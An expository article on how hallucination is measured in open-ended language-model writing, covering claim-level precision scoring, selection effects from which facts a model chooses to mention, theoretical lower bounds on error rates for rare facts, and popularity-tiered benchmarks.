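# Measuring hallucination in open-ended text when the model chooses the facts

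## What open-ended factuality evaluation measures

Open-ended factuality evaluation measures how accurate a language model's writing is when the model, not the question, determines which facts to state. Researchers call such writing open-ended generation, and their standard example is the short biography. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave three AI systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, for 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The average response had between 110 and 155 words, depending on the system, and contained between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information. Because the systems chose what to include, one biography might give a birthplace but skip the subject's schooling. Human checkers compared the pieces with Wikipedia and gave each system one percentage: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the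 web. All three systems are now obsolete, but evaluators still reduce dozens of statements chosen by a system to a single number.

### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. That is the entire definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Given any opening, the distribution yields a likelihood for every possible continuation. The likelihood of a passage of n tokens after a prompt x is a product of single steps:

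p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Developers fit these likelihoods by training the model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. To write, the software computes the likelihoods for the next token, picks one token, appends it and starts again. It can pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random. Nucleus sampling, a common way of drawing, uses only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. With random draws, the same prompt can produce texts with different facts.

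In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

A question about a birthday fixes the subject of the answer, but with a biography prompt, the same token-by-token process also determines whether a birthday appears at all. A fact slot is a question of fact that a text on the topic could answer, such as where the person was born, whether or not the text does answer it. The mention probability of a slot is the chance that a response makes any claim about it, right or wrong. If 19 biographies in 20 give a birthplace, that slot has a mention probability of 0.95, and an evaluator who reads a single response will almost certainly check it. The same evaluator will usually have no chance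 to check a slot with a mention probability of 0.05, however badly the model would have done on it.

The slots also differ in difficulty. A rare fact is one that seldom appears in training text. Evaluators usually can't count appearances, so they use page views or link counts instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from next-token training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such models make few errors on country capitals, which recur constantly. The bound holds in a simplified setting, and later training can lower the error rate, but it gives a reason to expect that a score will depend on which facts the test reaches.

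### Claims, sources and scores

To check a biography, an evaluator first divides it into claims. A claim, which many authors call an atomic fact, is a short statement that carries one piece of information, taken from a longer response so that it can be checked on its own. The sentence "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon" contains at least three claims: that Henry was Mary's father, that Catherine was her mother, and that Catherine was Henry's first wife. Whole sentences are a poor unit for checking because they are often only partly right. In the biography study, ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

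Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the evaluator decides how finely to divide a text. They add that the division should preserve hedges, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims.

The knowledge source is the text the evaluator checks claims against, such as Wikipedia or the results of a web search. Min and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. Support and truth can differ. When they re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, about 10% turned out to be annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. In one case it was on the page of a newspaper the man had worked for. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so most evaluators now use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the evidence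 supports a claim.

Factual precision is the fraction of a response's claims that the source supports. A biography with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 24/30, or 0.8. The percentages for the three systems above are averages of this fraction over all the biographies each system wrote. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong date of death lowers the score as much as a wrong title for a minor film.

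Factual recall is the share of the facts a response should include that it does include. If an editor listed 40 facts that belong in a biography and the response included 24 of them, recall would be 0.6. Measuring precision requires only the response and a source, but measuring recall requires a list like the editor's, which most open-ended prompts don't have. The biography study did not measure recall, but it gives an example of a missing fact. A short biography of Mary I of England has high precision. It states that she lost her place in the succession and later became queen in July 1553, but not how she got back into the succession, which a reader would surely want to know.

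A model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of the biography prompts and InstructGPT on 0.5%. The average score excludes abstentions, so a system that declines the obscure names can score higher than one that attempts them all. Min and colleagues therefore recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

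### Two meanings of hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first described machine translations unrelated to the text they were supposed to translate. Summarization researchers then applied it to any content the source document did not support, even if the content was true. As models began to write without a source document, the word came to include false statements about the world.

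*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, separates hallucination from factual error. It reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the text in the prompt (intrinsic hallucination). It uses "factuality" for correctness about the world, judged by an outside authority. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers 2021, in Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it has not hallucinated, because the answer agrees with its training data. In another, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model is asked where the document says they were held. If it answers "Paris", it is correct about the world but has hallucinated,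 because the answer contradicts the document.

The distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. Fresher information corrects an outdated answer, while abstention prevents an invented one. Outside evaluators find the distinction harder to apply because they can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves presume that most modern models have trained on Wikipedia, and check long responses against it. Below, hallucination has the broader sense of a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, whatever its origin. Kalai and colleagues use the word similarly, for confident, plausible falsehoods. Outdated answers and popular myths learned from the training text therefore count as hallucinations here, though neither would in *HalluLens*.

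### Three designs

The simplest test is a short question with a known answer. A widely used example is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the items are faulty. SimpleQA is a fixed-fact evaluation because the evaluator chooses every fact in advance, and the model chooses only whether to answer and what answer to give. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much that choice matters by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, but o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Some models had come close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA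 by then, but such a result does not directly measure what a model adds unasked when it writes a page.

In a sampled evaluation, such as the biography study, the model writes first and the evaluator then checks its claims. This design is the closest of the three to ordinary use, and it can catch errors that no question-setter would have thought to ask about, such as an invented film role. It also leaves the most to the model, including which fact slots to fill, how many claims to make, how vaguely to phrase them, and whether to respond at all. Evaluators can discourage short responses. Bang and colleagues, for instance, combine precision with a stand-in for recall that gives full credit only to responses with at least 32 supported claims, though this target does not determine which claims the model makes.

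In the remaining design, the model writes nothing. The evaluator prepares a true sentence and several false variants, then measures the likelihood the model assigns to each as a continuation of the same passage. The model passes if the true sentence gets the highest likelihood, adjusted for length. In one item, a judge named Donne "became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985"; a false variant changes the year to 1987. This is also a fixed-fact evaluation, and the model can't choose the topic or abstain. It is less like actual use, since a model may rank the true sentence first and still never write it. Wording can also distort the result. Bang and colleagues reviewed TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions whose multiple-choice version compares likelihoods, and found that over 200 responses marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. They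 suspect that a false option sometimes won because its tone was closer to the model's usual style. False variants that differ from the true sentence by only a word or two, as in the Donne example, make this less likely.

A test's design can change which of two models ranks higher. *HalluLens* includes a short-question test and a sampled test, both built from Wikipedia, and two models from 2024 rank in opposite order on these tests.

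| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong, of short answers given | Long prompts declined | Unsupported, of claims in long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 9% | 43% |

Llama looks more reliable than the other model on short questions, largely because it declined to answer more than half of them. On prompts that called for a paragraph or more, it seldom declined, and a larger share of its claims failed the check than the other model's. Neither model's error rates are directly comparable across the two tests, because the short questions drew on all of the Wikipedia pages and the long prompts drew only on the more prominent half. But both models faced the same prompts within each test, so the difference in pages doesn't explain the reversal. The obvious candidate is the models' freedom to abstain or choose which facts to state.

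### The early work, 2022 to 2023

Most research on factual errors before 2022 dealt with summaries, dialogue or question answering, where a reference text or a known answer was available. Lee, Ping and colleagues studied free continuation in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (June 2022). They gave models an opening sentence, which was sometimes false, and let the models continue from it. They then set aside sentences that stated no facts and compared the rest with Wikipedia. One of their two main measures was the share of named entities in the continuation, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant article. With nucleus sampling, this error fell from 63.7% for a model with 126 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 33.3% for one with 530 billion.

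In the first large study of open-ended factuality, greedy decoding lowered the largest model's error rate further, to 20.9%, but the text got worse because it became far more repetitive. The measure of variety, based on distinct four-word sequences, dropped from 0.90 to 0.08. In one sample about lung cancer, the model repeated the same sentence about annual diagnoses over and over.

*FACTSCORE* followed in May 2023 and checked claims instead of named entities, so it can catch a wrong relation between two correctly named people. Two months later, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) objected to both methods in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. They argued that tests which sample facts from the model "do not control the set of evaluated facts" and so over-represent common facts at the expense of rare ones. Even if every sampled claim is checked correctly, the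 score may describe only the knowledge that the model tends to display. Their alternative, FACTOR, is the source of the Donne example and compares likelihoods on sentences from a chosen body of text.

Even so, sampling is still widely used. In August 2026, *ElementCheck* introduced a new method for checking long texts and compared it with methods including SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, which all extract claims from text a model has already written and then look for evidence.

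## How the model's choice of facts changes the score

Muhlgay and colleagues objected that the sample gives too much weight to facts the model is likely to write and too little to rare ones. This distorts the score only if the model's accuracy differs between the facts it usually mentions and those it usually leaves out. A short calculation gives the size of the distortion.

### The effect of selection

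Suppose an evaluator could list every fact slot for a topic. For each slot, let q be the mention probability and t the chance that the model is right when it mentions the slot. Let E[ ] stand for the plain average over the list, in which every slot counts once. If the list has N slots and each mention produces one claim, an average response contains N × E[q] claims, and N × E[qt] of them are right. With perfect checking, the sampled score S is the share of claims that are right:

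S = E[qt] / E[q]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So E[qt] = E[q] × E[t] + Cov(q, t), and dividing by E[q] gives

S = E[t] + Cov(q, t) / E[q]

E[t] is the model's average accuracy over slots, counting rare and common slots equally. The added term is the effect of selection. It is zero if the model mentions every slot equally often or is equally accurate on all of them. If the model more often mentions the slots it is more likely to get right, the term is positive and the sampled score exceeds E[t]. Because the covariance is divided by E[q], the same covariance adds more to the score of a model that writes fewer claims.

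Mathematically, the term does not have to be positive. For example, biographies usually open with a date of birth, which may be among the hardest facts to get right for an obscure person. Experiments are needed to find out whether models mostly mention facts they get right.

t covers only the cases where the model mentions a slot. A model might mention a birthplace only when one answer is much more likely than the rest, and be less accurate when a user asks for the birthplace directly. E[t] can therefore be higher than the model's accuracy on direct questions.

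Some published scores, such as the one from Min and colleagues, average the precision of each response instead of pooling all claims. If a model gets 5 of 10 claims right in one biography and 36 of 40 in another, the average precision is 70%, while the share of all claims that are right is 82%. Averaging by response keeps long biographies from dominating the score, but the model still chooses which facts to include in each one. If abstentions are excluded, the model's choice of which people to write about also affects the score.

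### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each person has 20 common slots and 80 rare ones, and two models write a biography.

| | q, common | t, common | q, rare | t, rare | Claims per biography | Sampled score | Average over all slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 22 | 85% | 51% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 42 | 76% | 67% |

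Model A writes 18 claims about common slots and 4 about rare ones. On average, 17.1 of the common claims and 1.6 of the rare claims are right, for a total of 18.7 out of 22, or 85%. Model B also writes 18 common claims but adds 24 rare ones, and on average gets 31.9 out of 42 right, or 76%. B is more accurate on both common and rare slots, yet it scores nine points lower. Selection accounts for 34 points of A's score and about 8 of B's.

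The mention probabilities alone cause the reversal. If both models mentioned slots at A's rates, B would score 90% and A 85%; at B's rates, B would score 76% and A 64%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every group but worse in the total because the groups have different weights for each option. Here rare slots supply 57% of B's claims and only 18% of A's. A could raise its score to 95% by dropping the rare slots, without getting any more facts right, which is why some scores also penalize omission.

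### Evidence from position and length

Evaluators can't observe the mention probability of every slot, but a claim's position in the response is some evidence of it. Claims near the end are often the ones that would disappear if the response were shorter. Min and colleagues found that precision was significantly worse in the later parts of biographies for all three systems they tested. They suggested that facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, may be more common in training text, and that errors may propagate, with one wrong claim leading the model to make others. As some evidence of propagation, their checkers found claims that made sense only if an earlier, unsupported claim were true.

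The explanations affect the objection differently. If frequency is the cause, late claims concern slots that the model mentions less often and knows less well, so the covariance is positive. If propagation is the cause, the model might have got the same fact right elsewhere, and the decline would be little evidence about rare facts.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for biographies of the same 183 people at lengths of about 100 to 500 words. Precision, the share of claims that were correct, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 topics that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words and the long biography repeats the claims in the short one, about 89.5% of the claims in the additional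 400 words were correct, five points lower than in the first 100.

To test whether one error led to others, they marked each claim as right or wrong and measured whether errors came in runs. The correlation was only about 0.1 between neighboring claims and indistinguishable from zero between claims further apart. They then planted errors in the opening sentence of a biography, for instance moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the opening sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

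Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a longer preceding text makes a model less accurate, regardless of what that text contains. They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life, and varied the length of the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words. Precision in the career section barely changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%.

Precision was lower when the model had to write more about the same subject. When the researchers asked for 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 on career, precision was 86.0%. When they asked for 200 words on each subject in a single response, and combined two such responses for the same total length, precision was 88.3%. Other pairs of subjects gave similar differences, between 2.3 and 2.9 points. The researchers attribute this to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its more reliable facts first and then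 has to add less certain ones.

Exhaustion is a positive covariance between q and t. The study covers a single model, and the evidence for exhaustion comes from the model's output, since the researchers could not inspect what it had stored. Still, the planted errors are fairly direct evidence against propagation as the main cause. The effect is modest, with four points lost between 100 and 500 words, compared with 34 in the invented example. However, a 500-word biography still leaves many slots empty, and the experiment can't show how the model would have done on those.

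### Why models get rare facts wrong

*PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in training text. The lower bound that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a statistical reason for this. It builds on the problem of using a sample to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be one the sample does not contain. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Alan Turing's estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample made up of statements that appear exactly once. If a training set of ten statements has one that appears three times, two that appear twice each, and three that appear once, the estimate is 3 in 10.

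The other factor is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group all statements the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability matches the average frequency of the statements in the source.

Now take a model that only repeats its training statements. It gives every unseen statement a probability of zero, although about 30% of the source's future statements will be unseen ones, so it is not calibrated. To become calibrated it has to devote about 30% of its output to statements it has not seen. It has no means of telling which of those are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. With probability of at least 99%, in the simplest version of the result,

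hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For a large training set and a type of fact with many plausible falsehoods, the last two terms are close to zero.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The training documents contain no errors and at most one relevant fact each, they are independent draws from a fixed source, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala's example is what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The assumption fails if the person eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the pattern. The bound doesn't cover arithmetic either, because arithmetic truths follow from rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity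 of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on the bound and keeps this distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts.

The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear several times. The titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references need another explanation, such as limited capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops such an explanation. When true facts are rare among plausible falsehoods, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many falsehoods as facts, even if every true fact was in its training data.

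In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They count questions instead of statements. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. If s is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples N, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the miscalibration, then with probability of at least 99%

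error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, with 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms total about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability passes a threshold. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice the classifier's, and no classifier can do well on arbitrary facts it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be raised much.

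Both bounds depend on calibration, which training to predict text tends to produce because a miscalibrated model could usually improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have been through just the first stage of training. A system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. For today's assistants, the theory is therefore a reason to expect low t on rare slots, but it doesn't predict any particular score.

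Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that hallucination depends on how often the model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a calibrated model facing a large missing mass must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, the original bound became useless as the training set grew, so enough data might still have solved the problem. The new bound does not depend on the size of the training set. A model in this framework that only repeats its training statements never hallucinates, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by changing what it says, without learning anything.

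In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay well below the share of facts seen once. They then trained T5-Small, a small older language model, on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. In one run, about 28% of these facts appeared once.

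For the last third of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The share of false statements in free writing fell by roughly 40%, while the error rate on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" barely changed. Without the repetition, errors on those prompts kept falling slowly, but the share of false statements in free writing stayed higher. The model trained with repetition would therefore score better on a sampled test, and the model trained without it would score better on a test of prompted recall, much as with models A and B.

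Miao and Kearns attribute the drop to confidence. Repetition concentrates probability on statements the model has learned well, so the model produces uncertain ones less often. They warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. The result was different in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current assistants. Late repetition increased their hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. The experiment used small models and synthetic people, so it shows that the choice of facts can change a score substantially, but not that it does so in any commercial system.

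### Weighting each claim by 1/q

An obvious fix would be to correct for the selection by weighting each claim by 1/q, the inverse of its slot's mention probability. Survey statisticians do the same with households that are more or less likely to be sampled. A slot with a mention probability of 0.05 turns up in one response in 20 and counts 20 times when it does, so on average it counts once. Adding up the weights of the correct claims and dividing by the number of slots gives an estimate whose average is E[qt/q], which is E[t]. For Model A, the 17.1 correct common claims contribute 17.1/0.9 = 19 and the 1.6 correct rare claims contribute 1.6/0.05 = 32. The total is 51 out of 100 slots, which matches E[t], unlike the sampled score.

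The value of q is unknown, and it can't be read directly from the model's likelihoods because a single fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring probabilities at the level of facts may be intractable outside synthetic settings. An evaluator could instead estimate q by drawing many responses to the same prompt and counting how often each slot appears. The evaluator would have to decide which claims belong to the same slot, for instance whether "born in Yorkshire" and "born in Leeds" do. The sample would also have to be large, since a slot with a mention probability of 0.05 has a 36% chance of being absent from all of 20 responses.

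Even if the evaluator knew every q exactly, small values of q would make the estimate noisy. One correct claim about a rare slot gives Model A credit for 20 slots, and most biographies contain only a few such claims. If the model fills each slot independently, the weighted estimate from a single biography has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the ordinary sampled score. The evaluator would need roughly twelve times as many biographies to get the same precision. If A's mention probability on rare slots were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the standard deviation would be 56 points. Capping the weights would reduce the noise but restore part of the selection effect.

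Weighting cannot make up for a slot that the model never mentions, and models leave out facts even when the preceding text leads up to them. In a human study, Muhlgay and colleagues gave two models Wikipedia passages that each stopped just before a particular fact, then collected three continuations per passage. The continuation neither stated nor contradicted the fact in 59.5% of cases for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 54.3% for OPT-66B (66 billion). An evaluator needs an independent list of slots to notice such gaps in a biography, and with that list it is simpler to test the entries directly.

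Weights are much more practical when the evaluator fixes the facts and can count them. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) did both in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight small models on the same text from English Wikipedia. For each fact in a ready-made test, they counted the sentences that mentioned both its subject and its object, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. Each model ranked the possible answers by likelihood, so it could not skip a fact. The researchers grouped the facts by frequency and gave each group a weight of exp(−0.05 × l), where l is the lowest count in the group. A group that starts at one sentence gets a weight of 0.95, and one that started at 100 would get less than 0.01. With these weights, the best model's score fell from 34.4% to 27.9%.

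In that study, too, the ranking depended on which facts were counted. Among the four larger models, the GPT-2-based one was the most accurate on facts found in at least 1,024 sentences (87.5%) and the least accurate on all other facts (28.6%). Those very common facts made up only about 3% of the test, so the model's lead on them may be noise. The method also requires access to the training text.

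### What the sampled score is good for

Suppose a publisher plans to generate thousands of biographies with one prompt and wants to know what share of the statements will be false. The sampled score measures exactly that. Model A's average over slots, 51%, might suggest that about half of its statements are false, but only 15% are, because the slots it leaves empty add no false statements. Model A makes 3.3 false claims per biography and Model B makes 10.1, so a publisher worried about false statements might reasonably choose A. A publisher who wants informative biographies may still prefer B, which makes 32 true claims per biography to A's 19.

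The average over slots is not neutral either, because it depends on which slots the evaluator chose to list. If the evaluator had listed only half of the rare slots, Model A's average would be 58% instead of 51%. The average also gives a minor film role the same weight as a birthplace, although few readers would. A sampled score at least weights facts by how often the model includes them in what it writes for users.

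Min and colleagues add that tests with short answers miss errors that arise late in a long text. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Zhao and colleagues have found little error propagation. Muhlgay and colleagues describe sampling as complementary to their own controlled test, and expect the two together to give a fuller assessment than either alone.

The defense holds only for the prompts in the test. A score from "Tell me a bio of" measures precision on the kinds of facts that prompt elicits, and a different prompt elicits other kinds. In the length experiment, GPT-4o's general biographies of about 500 words had a precision of 90.5%. When Zhao and colleagues asked it for 400 words on the same people's early lives and 400 on their personal lives, precision was 82.5%, so the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled.

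## How prompts control the topic but not the facts

An evaluator who can't tell a model which facts to state can still choose what it writes about. In a sampled evaluation, the prompt set is the main control the evaluator has. If w(x) is the share of prompts about topic x and S(x) is the model's average precision on that topic, the overall score is

S = Σ w(x) × S(x)

The evaluator sets the weights w(x), but the model determines the mention probabilities within each topic, so S(x) still includes the effect of selection. A prompt about an obscure river will usually produce a text about that river, but the text may not give the river's length, source or tributaries. The model can instead write that the river supports local farming and wildlife, which is true of thousands of rivers.

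### Sampling topics by popularity

Min and colleagues grouped the people in their 2023 biography study by how often they appear in large bodies of training text. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most common group to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half, even though it could search the web. This was surprising because earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval largely removed the effect of rarity. The scores leave out abstentions, so the 16% covers only the obscure people ChatGPT wrote about.

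Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, applied the same idea to 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They retrieved every item in each class from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia. They kept the items with an English Wikipedia page and ranked them by the page's views in 2024. The head is the most-viewed items that together drew a third of the class's views, the torso is the items that drew the next third, and the tail is the rest. Because readers concentrate on a few pages, the head of the river class has just 81 rivers, or 0.2% of those with a page. The Yangtze is in the head, the Medjerda in the torso and England's River Yare in the tail.

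The researchers drew 1,000 items from each class, aiming for 100 from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, with an even spread across continents where possible. Only 20 disasters qualified for the head, so they took all 20 and added more from the tail. Three models then wrote about each item: GPT-5, released in 2025, and two much smaller models with public weights, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A judge model split the English responses into claims and compared each claim with the item's Wikipedia page.

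| Class | Model | Precision, head | Precision, torso | Precision, tail | Claims per response, head | Claims per response, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% | 30.0 | 27.2 |
| Rivers | Llama | 58% | 42% | 25% | 32.4 | 29.9 |
| Rivers | Qwen | 61% | 45% | 27% | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Disasters | Llama | 72% | 70% | 43% | 28.3 | 26.7 |
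| Disasters | Qwen | 74% | 70% | 42% | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Cars | Llama | 53% | 48% | 32% | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| Cars | Qwen | 58% | 49% | 35% | 29.8 | 27.7 |

Precision is lower in the tail for every model and class, but the number of claims falls by less than 10% in every row. The models therefore did not write much less about unfamiliar topics. On rivers, GPT-5's unsupported claims per response rose from roughly 8 in the head to roughly 14 in the tail, while its supported claims fell from about 22 to about 14.

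Some of the decline may come from the evidence, since obscure items tend to have short pages that omit many true facts. However, adding other Wikipedia pages as evidence raised the tail scores by at most six points and lowered some of them.

For the Chinese part of the study, the models wrote only about the 1,838 items that also have a Chinese Wikipedia page. Overall precision ranged from 21% to 42% across models and classes, compared with 31% to 67% in English. Llama's precision on rivers fell from 39% in the head to 15% in the tail, and GPT-5's fell from 50% to 35%. GPT-5's precision on disasters depended little on the tier, at 45%, 47% and 39% from head to tail. This may be because English page views define the tiers in both languages. For disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views is only 0.16, so an event in the tail may be well known to Chinese readers.

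The checking was also less reliable in Chinese, so part of the gap between the languages comes from the measurement. When Braslavski and colleagues translated the claims and evidence from the 2023 biography study into Chinese, their automated method gave an average precision of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human annotators.

### Whether models retreat to general statements

The same study found that responses about less popular rivers and disasters had a smaller vocabulary than responses about popular ones. The researchers joined the responses in each tier into one text and counted the different words as it grew. The count rose more slowly for the less popular tiers. For cars there was almost no difference.

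One would expect this if models used stock phrases when they had little information. Some of GPT-5's writing about minor storms reads that way. It wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength but brought heavy rainfall, localized flooding and gusty winds to coastal Texas and Louisiana. The judge model listed four claims for this sentence, three of which would fit almost any storm that reached that coast. A general statement counts as a claim just like a specific one, so the number of claims can stay steady even if a model's writing becomes more general.

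River lengths provide more direct evidence. The prompts asked both models about the same rivers. In the head tier, GPT-5 gave a length that the researchers could compare with Wikidata for 76 rivers, and Qwen for 78. In the tail, the counts were 420 for GPT-5 and 507 for Qwen. GPT-5 apparently omitted the length more often than Qwen when the river was obscure.

The vocabulary result is much weaker on its own, because the items in a tier may resemble each other. The head of the disaster class includes the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD and the 1958 megatsunami in Lituya Bay, Alaska, which take very different words to describe. Of the 1,000 disasters in the set, 301 have no location in Wikidata, and most of these are hurricanes. Hundreds of texts about hurricanes would repeat many words even if every statement in them were specific. The results for cars also weaken the retreat explanation. Llama's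 precision on cars fell from 53% to 32%, so it clearly had less information about the obscure ones, yet the vocabulary hardly shrank.

The drop in precision rules out a complete retreat to safe statements only if the page is a fair test of them, and it isn't always. Edouard's own page supported only the claim about gusty winds. The researchers found support for the other three claims after adding pages that link to it. A true but general statement can therefore lower the score on an obscure topic, and we can't tell from the score how much of the drop comes from such statements and how much from invented details.

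A better test would be to replace the river's name in each claim with that of another river in the same region and check what share of the claims are still true. If that share were higher in the tail, the models would be writing more generally about rivers they know less well. The present evidence makes a partial retreat to more general claims plausible for GPT-5 on rivers, and the vocabulary finding adds little to that evidence.

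### The rarest topics drop out

The tail in this study also leaves out many of the most obscure items. In preliminary experiments, Braslavski and colleagues found that many rare items had Wikipedia pages of only one or two sentences, too little to check a response against. So they excluded pages under 200 characters and pages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as too short and incomplete ("stubs").

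Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page and 17,783 have one that is not a stub. The stub filter removed 57% of the rivers with a page, compared with 8% of the disasters and 12% of the car models. The researchers call the resulting bias toward popular items modest, which seems fair for disasters and cars but not for rivers. GPT-5's 50% precision is for rivers that few people look up but that somebody has documented reasonably well. Its precision on the other 96% of rivers in Wikidata is unknown, but the trend across the tiers suggests it would be lower.

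Abstention can also lead evaluators to avoid rare topics. Bang and colleagues sorted 44,754 well-written Wikipedia pages into ten difficulty levels by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. They drew their long-form prompts only from the five easier levels, because models might decline so many prompts about rare topics that too little text would remain to check. Yet evaluators may most want to know how a model behaves on the rare topics where it abstains.

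### Narrowing the question

An evaluator can limit the model's choice of facts by asking a narrower question. Bang and colleagues give a language model one section of a Wikipedia page and have it write a prompt answerable from that section, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. They discard the prompt if a trial answer has fewer than four sentences. The long-form test has 250 prompts, and the software generates new ones for each evaluation so that developers can't train a model on them. A response to the Bejisa prompt can't consist mainly of the cyclone's dates and wind speeds, but the model can still choose between the death toll, the damage to crops and a general remark about flooding.

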